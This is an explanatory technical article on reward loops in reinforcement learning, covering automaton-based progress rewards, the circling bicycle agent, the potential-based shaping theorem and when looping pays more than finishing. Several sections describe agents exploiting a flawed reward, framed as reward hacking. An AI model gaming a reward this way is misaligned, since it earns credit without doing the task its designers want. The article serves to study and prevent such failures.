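# Reward loops in specification automata: how pay for progress can reward never finishing the task

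## Tracking a task with an automaton and paying for progress

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A reward loop is a cycle of situations that the program can repeat for a net gain in extra reward without doing its task. Careful design can produce such loops. The designer specifies the task precisely as a finite automaton, a machine with a handful of states and fixed rules for moving between them, which tracks progress on the task. Because a single reward at the end makes learning slow, the designer adds a smaller reward for every move toward the end. If there is no penalty for moving back, the program can do so and earn the same reward again.

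### Agents, rewards and returns

The program that learns is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual model of the two, a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the grid square where a robot stands. The agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. A policy gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. Training often runs in episodes, in each of which the agent starts afresh and acts until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

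What the agent tries to find is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return, and the same reward on the twentieth step adds about 0.14. A discount factor below 1 keeps the return finite even if the rewards never stop, and it makes the agent prefer rewards that come sooner.

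In this model the reward for a step depends on that step alone, which does not suit many ordinary tasks. *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a household robot that should open the refrigerator, take out an item and close the door immediately afterwards. Whether closing the door deserves a reward depends on what the robot did before. Such a reward is called non-Markovian, and an automaton is a compact way to record the part of the history that the reward depends on.

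### From a sentence to an automaton

To translate a task into an automaton, the designer first lists the few facts that matter to the task, such as "the robot is at a" or "the robot holds the coffee". A labelling function then labels each state of the environment with the facts from this list that are true there. The task is defined only in terms of the sequence of labels the agent produces as it moves.

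The next step is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first developed for reasoning about concurrent programs. LTL adds a few operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". "Next p" means that p holds one step from now, "eventually p" that p holds now or at some later step, and "always p" that p holds now and at every later step. "p until q" means that q comes true at some point and that p holds at every step before it. Camacho and colleagues give the example of a care robot whose patient must take medicine only after eating, which can be expressed with "until" as "no medicine until lunch".

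Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, call a task co-safe if every run that satisfies it begins with a good prefix, a finite stretch after which nothing can undo the success. "Eventually visit a" is co-safe, but "always recharge after a trip" is not, since the next trip could still break it. A designer can stay within this class by using only "next", "until" and "eventually" as time operators and by applying "not" only to single facts. Endless tasks, such as patrolling two rooms for ever, need a Büchi automaton, which accepts runs that visit accepting states infinitely often. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, train agents on both kinds of task.

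Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi showed in 2001 that every co-safe formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly its good prefixes. The automaton has a start state, one or more accepting states, and a rule that determines the next automaton state from the current one and the set of facts that are true. A good prefix stays good however the run continues, so the automaton never leaves the accepting states once it reaches one.

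The running example is the task "be at a, then at b on the next step", or "eventually (a and next b)" in LTL. Here a and b are adjacent squares of a grid, so the robot is never on both at once. The specification automaton has three states.

| Automaton state | What it records | Where it goes next | Distance to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | not at a on the latest step, task not done | q1 if a holds; otherwise stays | 2 |
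| q1 | at a on the latest step | q2 if b holds; stays if a still holds; back to q0 if neither holds | 1 |
| q2 (accepting) | task done | stays | 0 |

If a robot passes through a blank square, a, another blank square, a again and then b, the automaton moves through q0, q1, q0, q1 and q2. The return to q0 in the middle is correct because the task requires b on the step immediately after a. If the robot goes anywhere else, its visit to a doesn't count and it has to begin again.

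The last column of the table gives each state's distance to acceptance. The simplest measure is the number of transitions on the shortest path to an accepting state. Lacerda and colleagues weight each transition by its difficulty, defined as the base-2 logarithm of the number of all possible label sets divided by the number that trigger the transition. With two facts there are four label sets. The fact a is true in two of them, so the move from q0 to q1 has difficulty log₂(4/2) = 1, as does the move from q1 to q2. Both methods therefore give distances of 2, 1 and 0 for q0, q1 and q2. A state with no path to acceptance receives a fixed maximum, the number of facts times the number of automaton states.

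Either way, the distance depends only on the automaton, not on the layout of the environment. If b lay behind a locked door, q1 would still have distance 1. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) gives this as a possible reason why rewards based on the distance can favour the wrong policy.

### Combining the automaton with the environment

An agent that sees only the environment may lack the information it needs to act well. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a robot that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office. In the same corridor square, the robot should move toward the coffee machine if it is empty-handed and toward the office if it already has the coffee.

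The remedy is to give the agent both the environment state s and the automaton state q. Each such pair is a state of the product MDP. When the environment moves from s to s′, the automaton reads the labels of s′ and moves from q to the state its rule prescribes. The automaton adds no randomness, so the transition probabilities are those of the environment. A grid of 100 squares and an automaton of three states give at most 300 pairs. The training program need not list them in advance; Kwon and colleagues update the automaton alongside the environment at each step. A policy that chooses actions based on these pairs needs no further memory. Relative to the environment alone, it is a policy with a small memory, and Lacerda and colleagues describe the automaton states as its modes.

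Rewards can now also depend on the automaton's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues propose the reward machine, an automaton whose transitions output rewards. Their machine for the coffee task outputs 1 when the robot brings coffee to the office without breaking any decorations, and 0 otherwise.

### Why reward only at acceptance is hard to learn from

A reward of that kind is faithful to the task but sparse, since almost every step brings no reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that all unsuccessful attempts have the same total reward, so nothing guides the agent's search before it first reaches the goal. A robot that reached a and missed b by one square gets the same feedback as one that never left its corner. After the first success, the agent still has to work out which of its many actions contributed to it.

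An untrained agent's chance of finishing a task falls quickly as the task gets longer. If an agent moving at random has a one in ten chance of completing each of three successive steps within an episode, it will complete all three in about one episode in a thousand and learn nothing from the other 999. Kwon and colleagues write that with sparse rewards, training may need hundreds of thousands of exploratory episodes to settle on a good policy. According to Camacho and colleagues, planning programs that look only a few steps ahead have a similar problem, because a reward further away does not influence their choices.

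Hau and Abate measured the effect of extra reward for reaching intermediate automaton states on a slippery ten-by-ten grid, where the agent had to reach three goals in order. With the extra reward, their method converged in 75 episodes. Without it, the agent satisfied the task only 5.67% of the time after 75 episodes, and the method took 175 episodes to converge, at about the same final level. On a task this small, sparse reward delayed learning but did not prevent it. Hau and Abate expect the difference to matter most for long sequences, which is plausible, though this comparison covers only one task.

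A second reason to reward partial progress is that some tasks cannot be finished. Lacerda and colleagues worked with robots that make security checks in offices, where a closed door can prevent a robot from completing its round. They still wanted the robot to check as many rooms as it could. A reward given only at acceptance does not distinguish a robot that checks all the open rooms from one that stays at its charging station.

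### Paying for progress

A progress reward is an extra reward for moving the automaton to a state with a smaller distance to acceptance. One of the training schemes in *RLAF* (2025) gives the agent 1 for each automaton transition that completes a step of the task and subtracts 0.1 for every other action, to discourage wandering. *DeepDFA* (2026) assigns rewards to the automaton states according to their distance from the nearest final state. Its eight-state example has four levels of reward, compared with two under a sparse scheme. One of Kwon and colleagues' baselines is a "naive" rule that gives 1 if the distance falls and acceptance is still possible, and 0 otherwise.

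That baseline is a clipped progress reward, one that pays for moves forward and charges nothing for moves back. If d(q) is the distance to acceptance of the automaton state q, and q′ is the next automaton state, the version that pays in proportion to the progress is

progress reward = max(0, d(q) − d(q′)).

Both versions give the same rewards in the running example. The agent earns 1 for moving from q0 to q1, 1 for moving from q1 to q2, and nothing for any other move. Without the "max(0, …)", falling from q1 to q0 would give a reward of −1. *AtomicRL* (2026), a method for training robots on long manipulation tasks, does not clip its progress reward, so the reward can be negative. Clipping may look harmless, because an agent that slips back has already wasted time and must repeat the step, so a further penalty can seem redundant.

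But the robot earns the reward again each time it repeats the step. When it walks to a, the automaton moves to q1 and the robot receives a reward. When it then steps onto a blank square, the automaton returns to q0 without a penalty. The robot can step onto a again for another reward, and repeat this until the episode ends without ever going to b. Each reward is for a real advance of the automaton, but the return to q0 undoes that advance, so the task is no nearer to completion than after the first visit. Whether circling earns more than finishing depends on the discount factor, the length of the circuit and the reward at acceptance. If it does earn more, an agent that circles forever has learned correctly, and the fault is in the reward. Hau and Abate mention this behaviour, in which an agent moves back and forth between two intermediate automaton states for reward, and they keep a list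 of the states not yet visited to prevent it.

Some automata don't allow this. The automaton for the task "visit a and visit b at some time", in either order, has a start state, a state for "a visited", a state for "b visited" and an accepting state, with distances 2, 1, 1 and 0. Once the robot has visited a, the automaton stays in "a visited" until the robot reaches b. No transition increases the distance, so the same clipped reward can total at most 2, however long the robot wanders. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) has an equivalent example with two keys, in which "eventually key A" stays true once the agent has picked up key A.

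A rise in the distance is not enough by itself to create a loop either. In a grid task from Kwon and colleagues, a robot must collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in any order, and avoid a yellow one. Touching the yellow flag too early sends the automaton from distance 2 or 1 to a trap state at distance 15. This setback is much larger than the one in the running example, but no transition leads out of the trap, so the agent cannot earn any reward a second time. A loop requires a setback that the automaton can recover from, and the running example has one because of the words "on the very next step".

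## 1998 to 1999: the bicycle that rode in circles and the theorem on shaping rewards

Reward loops can occur without an automaton. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to train an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, but in their first experiments the agent rode in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced failures of this sort to the form of the extra reward and proved which form is safe in every environment. Potentials computed from an automaton came two decades later and rely on their theorem.

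### The bicycle experiment

The agent had to learn to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the balancing task. The simulated bicycle has a vertical front fork, which simplifies the equations but makes the bicycle harder to ride. At every time step the agent receives the bicycle's lean angle, the first and second derivatives of that angle, and the handlebars' position and turning speed. It then chooses how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight to one side.

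For balancing alone, the only feedback was a punishment for falling over. The longest ride in the first 151 attempts covered 7 metres. The 40 agents each fell about 500 times, on average, before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds, at which point training stopped.

The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), estimates the expected return from each action in each situation. After every step it adds the reward just received to γ times the estimate for the next situation and action, and moves the old estimate towards that sum. λ determines how far back a correction reaches. Each choice leaves a trace that is multiplied by γλ at each step, and a fall lowers the estimates for recent choices in proportion to their remaining traces. Randløv and Alstrøm used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so a fall lowers the estimate for a choice made ten steps earlier by about 54% as much as the estimate for the last choice.

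A punishment for falling does not show the agent which way to ride, and the goal was 1,000 metres from the start, too far for a beginner to reach by accident. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology in which a trainer rewards rough approximations to the desired behaviour. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote. Klassen (2016) quotes this passage in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, as proof that the problem is not artificial.

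Suppose the agent earns reward in proportion to the ground it gains toward a distant goal and loses nothing when it moves away. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 50 metres brings the bicycle about 100 metres closer to the goal and then takes it the same distance back. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, ten laps earn about as much reward as riding all the way there, and there is no limit on the number of laps.

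On the same assumption, though, the agent could have earned more reward at the start by riding straight than by circling. A 314-metre lap is rewarded for only 100 metres, whereas a straight ride is rewarded for every metre until the bicycle arrives. The agent may have settled on circles because it could ride them. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) mentions a reinforcement-learning approach that took 1,700 practice rides and still could not manage a straight line. If that is the explanation, a loop can be a problem under a faulty reward even when it is not the best policy, as long as it is rewarded and the agent finds it before anything better.

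Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined problem, using one neural network for balance and another for steering. Their account of the circles does not explain how to tell in advance whether an extra reward will have this effect.

### A version small enough to add up

Klassen reduces the bicycle to four positions in a row, s1 to s4, with a goal after the last. Each move between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1, the move from s4 to the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To help the agent learn to go forward, the designer adds a reward of 3 for every step towards s4. Alternatively, the designer can give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and add the change in potential to the reward at every move, whether it is a rise or a fall.

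| Behaviour | Task reward | With 3 extra per forward step | With changes in potential added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One step forward and one back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight from s1 to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the forward bonus, each round trip between two positions earns 1. Going straight to the goal earns 106, so the agent has collected more than that after 107 round trips, and it can still go to the goal afterwards. At any point, making one more round trip before finishing earns more than finishing immediately. A goal worth 1,000 would not help, because the agent would only need more round trips to exceed it.

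With the potentials, the agent gets the same bonus for moving forward, but a step back takes away the 3 it gained. A round trip then totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything. The goal and s4 both have a potential of 9, so the final move still earns 100. Going straight to the goal is again the best policy.

The direct ride from s1 earns 106 instead of 97. The difference of 9 is the potential of the goal minus the potential of s1, and every other route from s1 to the goal gains the same amount. The designer has therefore changed the rewards the agent receives along the way without changing how its routes compare.

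### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues consider an MDP with reward R, to which the designer adds a shaping reward F that may depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. The shaping reward is potential-based if some function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, satisfies

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that with such an F, a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R alone. This holds for any function Φ, so a designer who puts high potentials in the wrong places may slow the agent's learning but won't change which policies are optimal.

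The proof, which Klassen sets out line by line, needs one piece of notation. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. This function satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ].

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

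Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R − Φ(s) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ].

Then add γΦ(s′) on the right and take it away again. The subtraction can go inside the maximum, because Φ(s′) is the same number whichever action a′ the agent chooses:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ].

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. If Q̂(s, a) stands for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes

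Q̂(s, a) = E[ R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ].

This is the Bellman equation for the MDP with the shaped reward. When γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, a Bellman equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal values in the shaped problem. Shaping therefore shifts the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, −Φ(s). The action that ranked highest before still ranks highest, which proves the theorem.

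The same identity holds for the value of any fixed policy, so a policy that falls slightly short of the optimum in the shaped problem falls short by the same amount in the original one. This matters in practice because training seldom ends at an exact optimum.

Without discounting, the theorem also requires a final state that the agent never leaves and in which it earns nothing more. Every policy must reach that state with probability 1, and the potential there must be 0. Strictly speaking, Klassen's row of positions violates two of these conditions, because an agent that shuttles between s1 and s2 never reaches the end, and the goal has potential 9. The second violation is harmless because subtracting 9 from every potential gives −9, −6, −3, 0 and 0 at the goal, and all the differences stay the same.

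### Why a loop earns nothing

The proof compares values state by state. Adding up the shaping rewards along a single run shows the effect of loops more directly. According to *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the unchanged total around a loop originally motivated potential-based shaping.

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The shaping reward on step t counts for γ^t times its size, so its contribution to the return is

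γ^t (γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) = γ^{t+1} Φ(s_{t+1}) − γ^t Φ(s_t).

The first term on the right for one step is the term that the next step subtracts. Over N steps everything cancels except the two ends:

total discounted shaping reward = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. It depends on where the run starts, where it stops and how long it takes, but not on the route. If the run ends in a final state with potential 0, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every route. If a time limit cuts the run short after N steps, the total also includes a remainder of γ^N Φ(s_N). *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, which leaves about 4% of the last potential.

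An N-step loop from state s₀ collects a total shaping reward of (γ^N − 1)Φ(s₀). This is 0 without discounting, but with discounting a short loop collects a small amount, which is positive if Φ(s₀) is negative. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, states the guarantee as the absence of any cycle with a net benefit from shaping, which needs some care when potentials are negative. For example, with γ = 0.99, a two-step loop from a state with potential −10 collects about 0.2 in shaping reward, and repeating it forever collects 10. But an agent that goes to a final state with potential 0 also collects 10 in shaping reward, and gets the reward for the task as well. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the guarantee in a form that covers this case, saying that single steps within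 a cycle may earn shaping reward but no policy gains by looping.

A bonus for forward moves alone does not telescope, because it lacks the negative terms that would cancel the positive ones. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate the total bonus around a closed loop. The potential must fall by as much as it rises, so the rises make up half of all the movement. If the bonus equals the rises, its total is half the sum of the absolute changes, which is positive on every loop where the potential changes. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 and falls by 3 on a round trip, so the bonus is half of 6, or 3.

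They also tried such a bonus on a learning agent. The agent must cross a nine-by-nine grid to a goal in the far corner, through the single opening in a line of wall or lava, and sees only a small area around itself. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and with the bonus it can earn a discounted total of about 2.0, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. No agent learned the task in 20 runs with the bonus. These failures could have had causes other than looping, but all other training settings were the same as in the runs with potentials.

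### What the converse claims

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that if a shaping reward is not potential-based, it leads the agent in some environment to a policy that is not optimal for the task.

An example with two routes shows why. Suppose an agent in state s1 can finish the task directly or go to state s2 and finish from there. A potential-based reward gives both routes the same discounted shaping total, because they start and end in the same places. Suppose another shaping reward gives them different totals. One can then build an environment with only these two routes and set the task rewards so that the route with less shaping reward is better by half the difference. The agent still takes the worse route, because its extra shaping reward outweighs the other route's advantage.

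Suppose the direct route earns 10 and the route through s2 earns 9, without discounting. A designer who regards s2 as progress adds 3 for the move from s1 to s2. The route through s2 now earns 12, so the agent prefers it. If the designer had instead given s2 a potential of 3, and s1 and the end a potential of 0, the agent would have gained 3 on entering s2 and lost 3 on leaving it, and the totals would have stayed at 10 and 9.

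It remains to check that a reward with equal totals on all such pairs of routes must be potential-based. Define Φ(s) as minus the shaping reward for finishing directly from s, and let the end have potential 0. The two totals are equal when

F(s1, end) = F(s1, s2) + γF(s2, end),

and replacing the two finishing rewards by −Φ(s1) and −Φ(s2) gives F(s1, s2) = γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1). So any reward that is not potential-based gives unequal totals somewhere, and an environment in which it misleads is there to be built. (If the reward depends on the action as well, two actions that lead to the same state but earn different extra rewards can play the part of the two routes.)

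This argument uses an environment built for the purpose, and the designer's own environment may be very different. Ng and colleagues therefore say only that other shaping rewards may lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the MDP. One such assumption is that the agent can never undo its progress, as in the task "visit a and visit b at some time". In that case, without discounting, the clipped progress reward is a difference of potentials, with Φ equal to minus the distance, so the theorem covers it.

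*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises all the changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies of a single known task. That set is more relevant to a designer who knows the environment thoroughly, but such a designer would hardly need reinforcement learning. Designers usually know the task but not the environment, and then only the potential-based form is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

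### Potentials and the speed of learning

The theorem concerns the policy at the end of learning and doesn't address how quickly the agent finds it. Wiewiora showed that an agent receiving the shaping reward makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives no shaping reward but starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. A potential therefore works as a first guess that experience gradually corrects, and its usefulness depends on how good the guess is.

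The ideal guess for Φ is the optimal value of each state, V\*(s), which is the largest Q\*(s, a) in that state. With Φ = V\*, the expected shaped reward for an action is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). This is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. A designer who needs to train an agent doesn't know V\*, but can often estimate it.

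Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The random moves also satisfy the condition that every policy reaches the end, since even an agent that always tries to move away from the goal will eventually reach it.

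Because an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, a reasonable estimate of the optimal value is

Φ₀(s) = −(number of squares to the goal, along rows and columns) / 0.8.

In the middle of the grid, an attempt to approach the goal now earns 0 on average, because the expected rise in potential cancels the penalty for the step. An attempt to move away earns −2. Without shaping, both earn −1, and the agent cannot tell which is better until updates to its value estimates have spread back from the goal. Ng and colleagues compared learning with Φ₀, with half of Φ₀ and with no shaping. Under the halved potential, the two attempts earn −0.5 and −1.5, so even a guess that is wrong by a factor of two still favors approaching the goal.

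Their other grid has flags numbered 1 to 4, which the agent must pick up in order before it goes to the goal G. They enlarged the state to include the flags collected so far, much as a product MDP does, although they used no automaton. The potential depends on the stage of the task:

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t,

where n is the number of subgoals that the agent has accomplished and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach G.

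The formula treats the task as five legs of equal length. After n subgoals, 5 − n legs remain, and the 0.5 is subtracted because the agent is on average halfway through its current leg. If t is a fixed 40 steps, the potential starts at −36 and rises to −28, −20, −12 and −4 as the agent picks up the flags. Each flag earns a shaping reward of 8, and wandering between flags earns none. Ng and colleagues also tested a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁.

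They plotted learning speed for each potential and for no shaping, and Klassen concludes from the experiments that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice. The grids favoured that conclusion because they had no walls, so counting squares gave nearly the right distance, and the designers knew enough about the slips to correct for them.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that the choice of potential matters when there are obstacles. On the map with lava, a potential based on the shortest open path made their agent learn faster than no shaping did. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable gain and more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava early in training. On the map with a wall, with the agent's view reduced to five by five squares, some runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. The theorem guarantees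 that a loop is not the best policy, but a learning algorithm may still fail to find a better one.

The grid with flags did not test the theorem's protection against loops, because an agent keeps each flag it picks up and so cannot earn the reward for it twice.

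## How progress rewards on automaton states come to pay for looping

The agent in the grid with flags could never lose a flag, but the robot in the running example can return to an earlier automaton state without a penalty and earn the same progress reward twice. Whether it benefits from repeating this forever depends on the automaton, the environment, the discount factor and the reward for finishing.

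### Deriving rewards from formulas

Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove studied rewards that depend on an agent's past behaviour in 1996. In the 2010s, several groups began deriving such rewards from temporal logic. Derya Aksaray and colleagues (2016) rewarded an agent according to a formula's robustness, which measures how comfortably a run satisfies the formula or how badly it fails. The agent's state must then include the last few steps of its history, and the number of possible histories grows very fast. Because of this growth, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues could not run the method on their larger tasks in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022). Li and colleagues also used robustness in 2017. Kwon and colleagues describe that work as one of the first applications of temporal logic to reward design.

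Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2014) and Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) used an automaton to record the history instead, but Balakrishnan and colleagues object that automaton-based methods tend to give the agent sparse rewards. The distance to acceptance could be used to provide more frequent rewards. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes used a measure of task progress for planning in 2015, and by 2020 Abolfazl Lavaei and colleagues were rewarding learning agents for changes in a number computed from the transitions remaining. *Distributed Control using Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping* (2022) compares a similar number, the smallest weighted sum of transitions to a final state, to potential energy.

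*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) lists three uses of a specification besides progress rewards: a test at the end of training, a single reward at acceptance, and a monitor that restricts the agent's actions or adds to its state. None of these rewards the agent for an intermediate step, so none can reward it for repeating one.

### Four conditions for a reward loop

First, the automaton must have a cycle that avoids its accepting states. In the running example, "be at a, then at b on the next step", q0 and q1 form such a cycle. This restriction matters for endless tasks. If the task is to patrol between an office and a coffee room forever, the automaton passes through an accepting state on every round, and an agent that collects a reward each time is doing what the designer wanted.

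The environment must also let the agent repeat the cycle. Each transition of an automaton requires certain labels, and some combinations of labels never occur. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that must keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region. One cycle in its automaton requires the agent to be in the yellow and green regions at the same time, which is impossible because they do not overlap. Other cycles can be completed only once, for instance if the agent uses up the object that made a label true.

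The third condition is that the extra rewards around the cycle, each discounted for its delay, add up to more than zero. A clipped progress reward meets this condition on every cycle where the distance to acceptance changes, because it is positive each time the distance falls and zero when the distance rises again. Discounting shrinks these rewards but cannot make their sum negative.

A cycle earns no reward if all its states are the same distance from acceptance. Suppose the task is "be at a and then at c on the next step, or be at b and then at d on the next step", and a and b are neighbouring squares. A robot that walks back and forth between a and b switches between two automaton states, but each is one transition from acceptance. The robot earns a reward when it reaches the first of these squares and nothing after that.

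Finally, looping has to yield more total reward than finishing. Completing the task ends the progress reward, because no state is closer to acceptance than an accepting one. A loop usually yields less reward per step than finishing does, but its reward continues. If the loop's total is still lower, the reward does not misdirect an agent that finds the best policy. However, a learning algorithm may settle on the loop before it finds anything better, as the bicycle agent perhaps did.

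### The running example in numbers

Suppose the robot stands on a blank square next to a, and b lies on the other side of a. Each move forward earns 1, so stepping on and off a for ever earns a reward on every second step:

return for looping = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²).

Finishing at once earns 1 + γ. With γ = 0.99, looping earns about 50.25 and finishing earns 1.99.

A designer may try to correct this with a completion bonus B, which the agent receives on reaching q2. Finishing at once then earns 1 + γ(1 + B), and this exceeds the return for looping when

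B > γ/(1 − γ²) − 1.

| Discount factor | Looping for ever | Finishing at once, no bonus | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.50 | none |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.90 | 3.74 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 1.99 | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 500.25 | 2.00 | 498.75 |

Without a bonus, finishing is better only if γ is below about 0.62. Designers usually choose values much closer to 1 so that the agent considers distant rewards, and in that range the bonus needed to make finishing better grows roughly tenfold each time 1 − γ shrinks to a tenth. With a progress reward of 1, a bonus of 10 is more than enough at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 looping still earns far more than finishing.

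Looping for a while and then finishing never earns more than the better of looping forever and finishing immediately. If the robot makes n laps before finishing, its return is a weighted average of the returns from those two strategies, with weight 1 − γ²ⁿ on looping forever and γ²ⁿ on finishing immediately. So below the threshold the best policy never completes the task, and above it the best policy completes the task immediately.

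The threshold also depends on the layout. If walls force the robot to take k steps to get from a back to a, looping earns 1/(1 − γᵏ), and the bonus must exceed γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γᵏ) − 1. At γ = 0.99, a ten-step lap lowers the threshold to about 8.6, and with a lap of 70 steps or more, finishing is better even without a bonus. A long route to the end of the task raises the threshold. In a different task, where the last leg takes 100 steps but the agent can lose and regain its latest reward in two, the bonus must exceed about 134 because the agent would receive it so late.

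Even if the robot has a 5% chance of breaking down on each lap before it gets back to a, looping has an expected return of 1/(1 − 0.95γ²), or about 14.5 at γ = 0.99, which is still seven times the return for finishing. Suppose instead that looping is safe but the move to b succeeds only half the time. If a failure ends the run, the threshold rises from 48.75 to about 98.5. If a failure leaves the robot on a blank square, the threshold stays at 48.75, because the robot can return to a and collect the reward again.

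Episodes of fixed length give a different result. In 20 steps without discounting, the robot can earn 10 by stepping onto a ten times, or 11 if it also steps onto b on the twentieth step. An agent that sees the clock therefore does best to loop for 18 steps and complete the task in the last two. This meets the specification, but one slip on the final step leaves the task unfinished. A completion bonus does not make the agent finish sooner, since the bonus is the same on step 20 as on step 2. An agent that cannot see the clock, and always makes the same move from a, earns 2 by finishing at once or 10 by looping throughout, so a bonus above 8 is enough to make finishing the better choice.

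Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose the true reward is 1 at acceptance and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, finishing at once earns 0.99 in true reward and looping earns 0, but under the clipped progress reward looping earns 50.25 and finishing at once earns 1.99, so the two functions are hackable. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, nearly any two reward functions are hackable. The exceptions are pairs that agree on the ranking of all policies and pairs in which one function gives every policy the same value. Hackability is therefore too common to serve as a warning by itself, but a reward loop is a narrower fault that a designer can trace to particular transitions.

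### Charging for the way back

The obvious repair is to remove the clipping, so that the extra reward is d(q) − d(q′) in both directions and the robot pays back its 1 when it steps off a. Without discounting, each lap comes to exactly zero. With discounting, a small profit remains, because the reward arrives one step before the charge. Starting from q0, a lap earns

1 − γ,

which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The starting point matters here. An agent that begins in q1 pays the charge first, and its lap comes to −0.01.

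Lavaei and colleagues' reward, as Balakrishnan and colleagues restate it, is an undiscounted difference of this kind. For the running example, the formula gives q0, q1 and q2 the values 0, κ/2 and 1, where κ is a constant that the designer chooses. Entering q1 gives a reward of κ/2, and returning to q0 gives −κ/2. Balakrishnan and colleagues maximise the undiscounted total over an episode, so a lap adds nothing to it. With a discount factor γ, the same formula would give a net reward of (1 − γ)κ/2 per lap.

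The undiscounted difference resembles potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe, except that it lacks the factor γ. Let the potential Φ(q) be −d(q). The extra reward is then Φ(q′) − Φ(q), and

Φ(q′) − Φ(q) = [γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)] + (1 − γ)Φ(q′).

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The remainder is an extra reward on every step, proportional to the potential of the next state. Adding 2 to all the potentials does not change the left-hand side, so q0, q1 and q2 can equally have potentials of 0, 1 and 2. The last term then rewards lingering. At γ = 0.99, the agent receives 0.01 for every step that leaves the automaton in q1 and 0.02 for every step that leaves it in q2.

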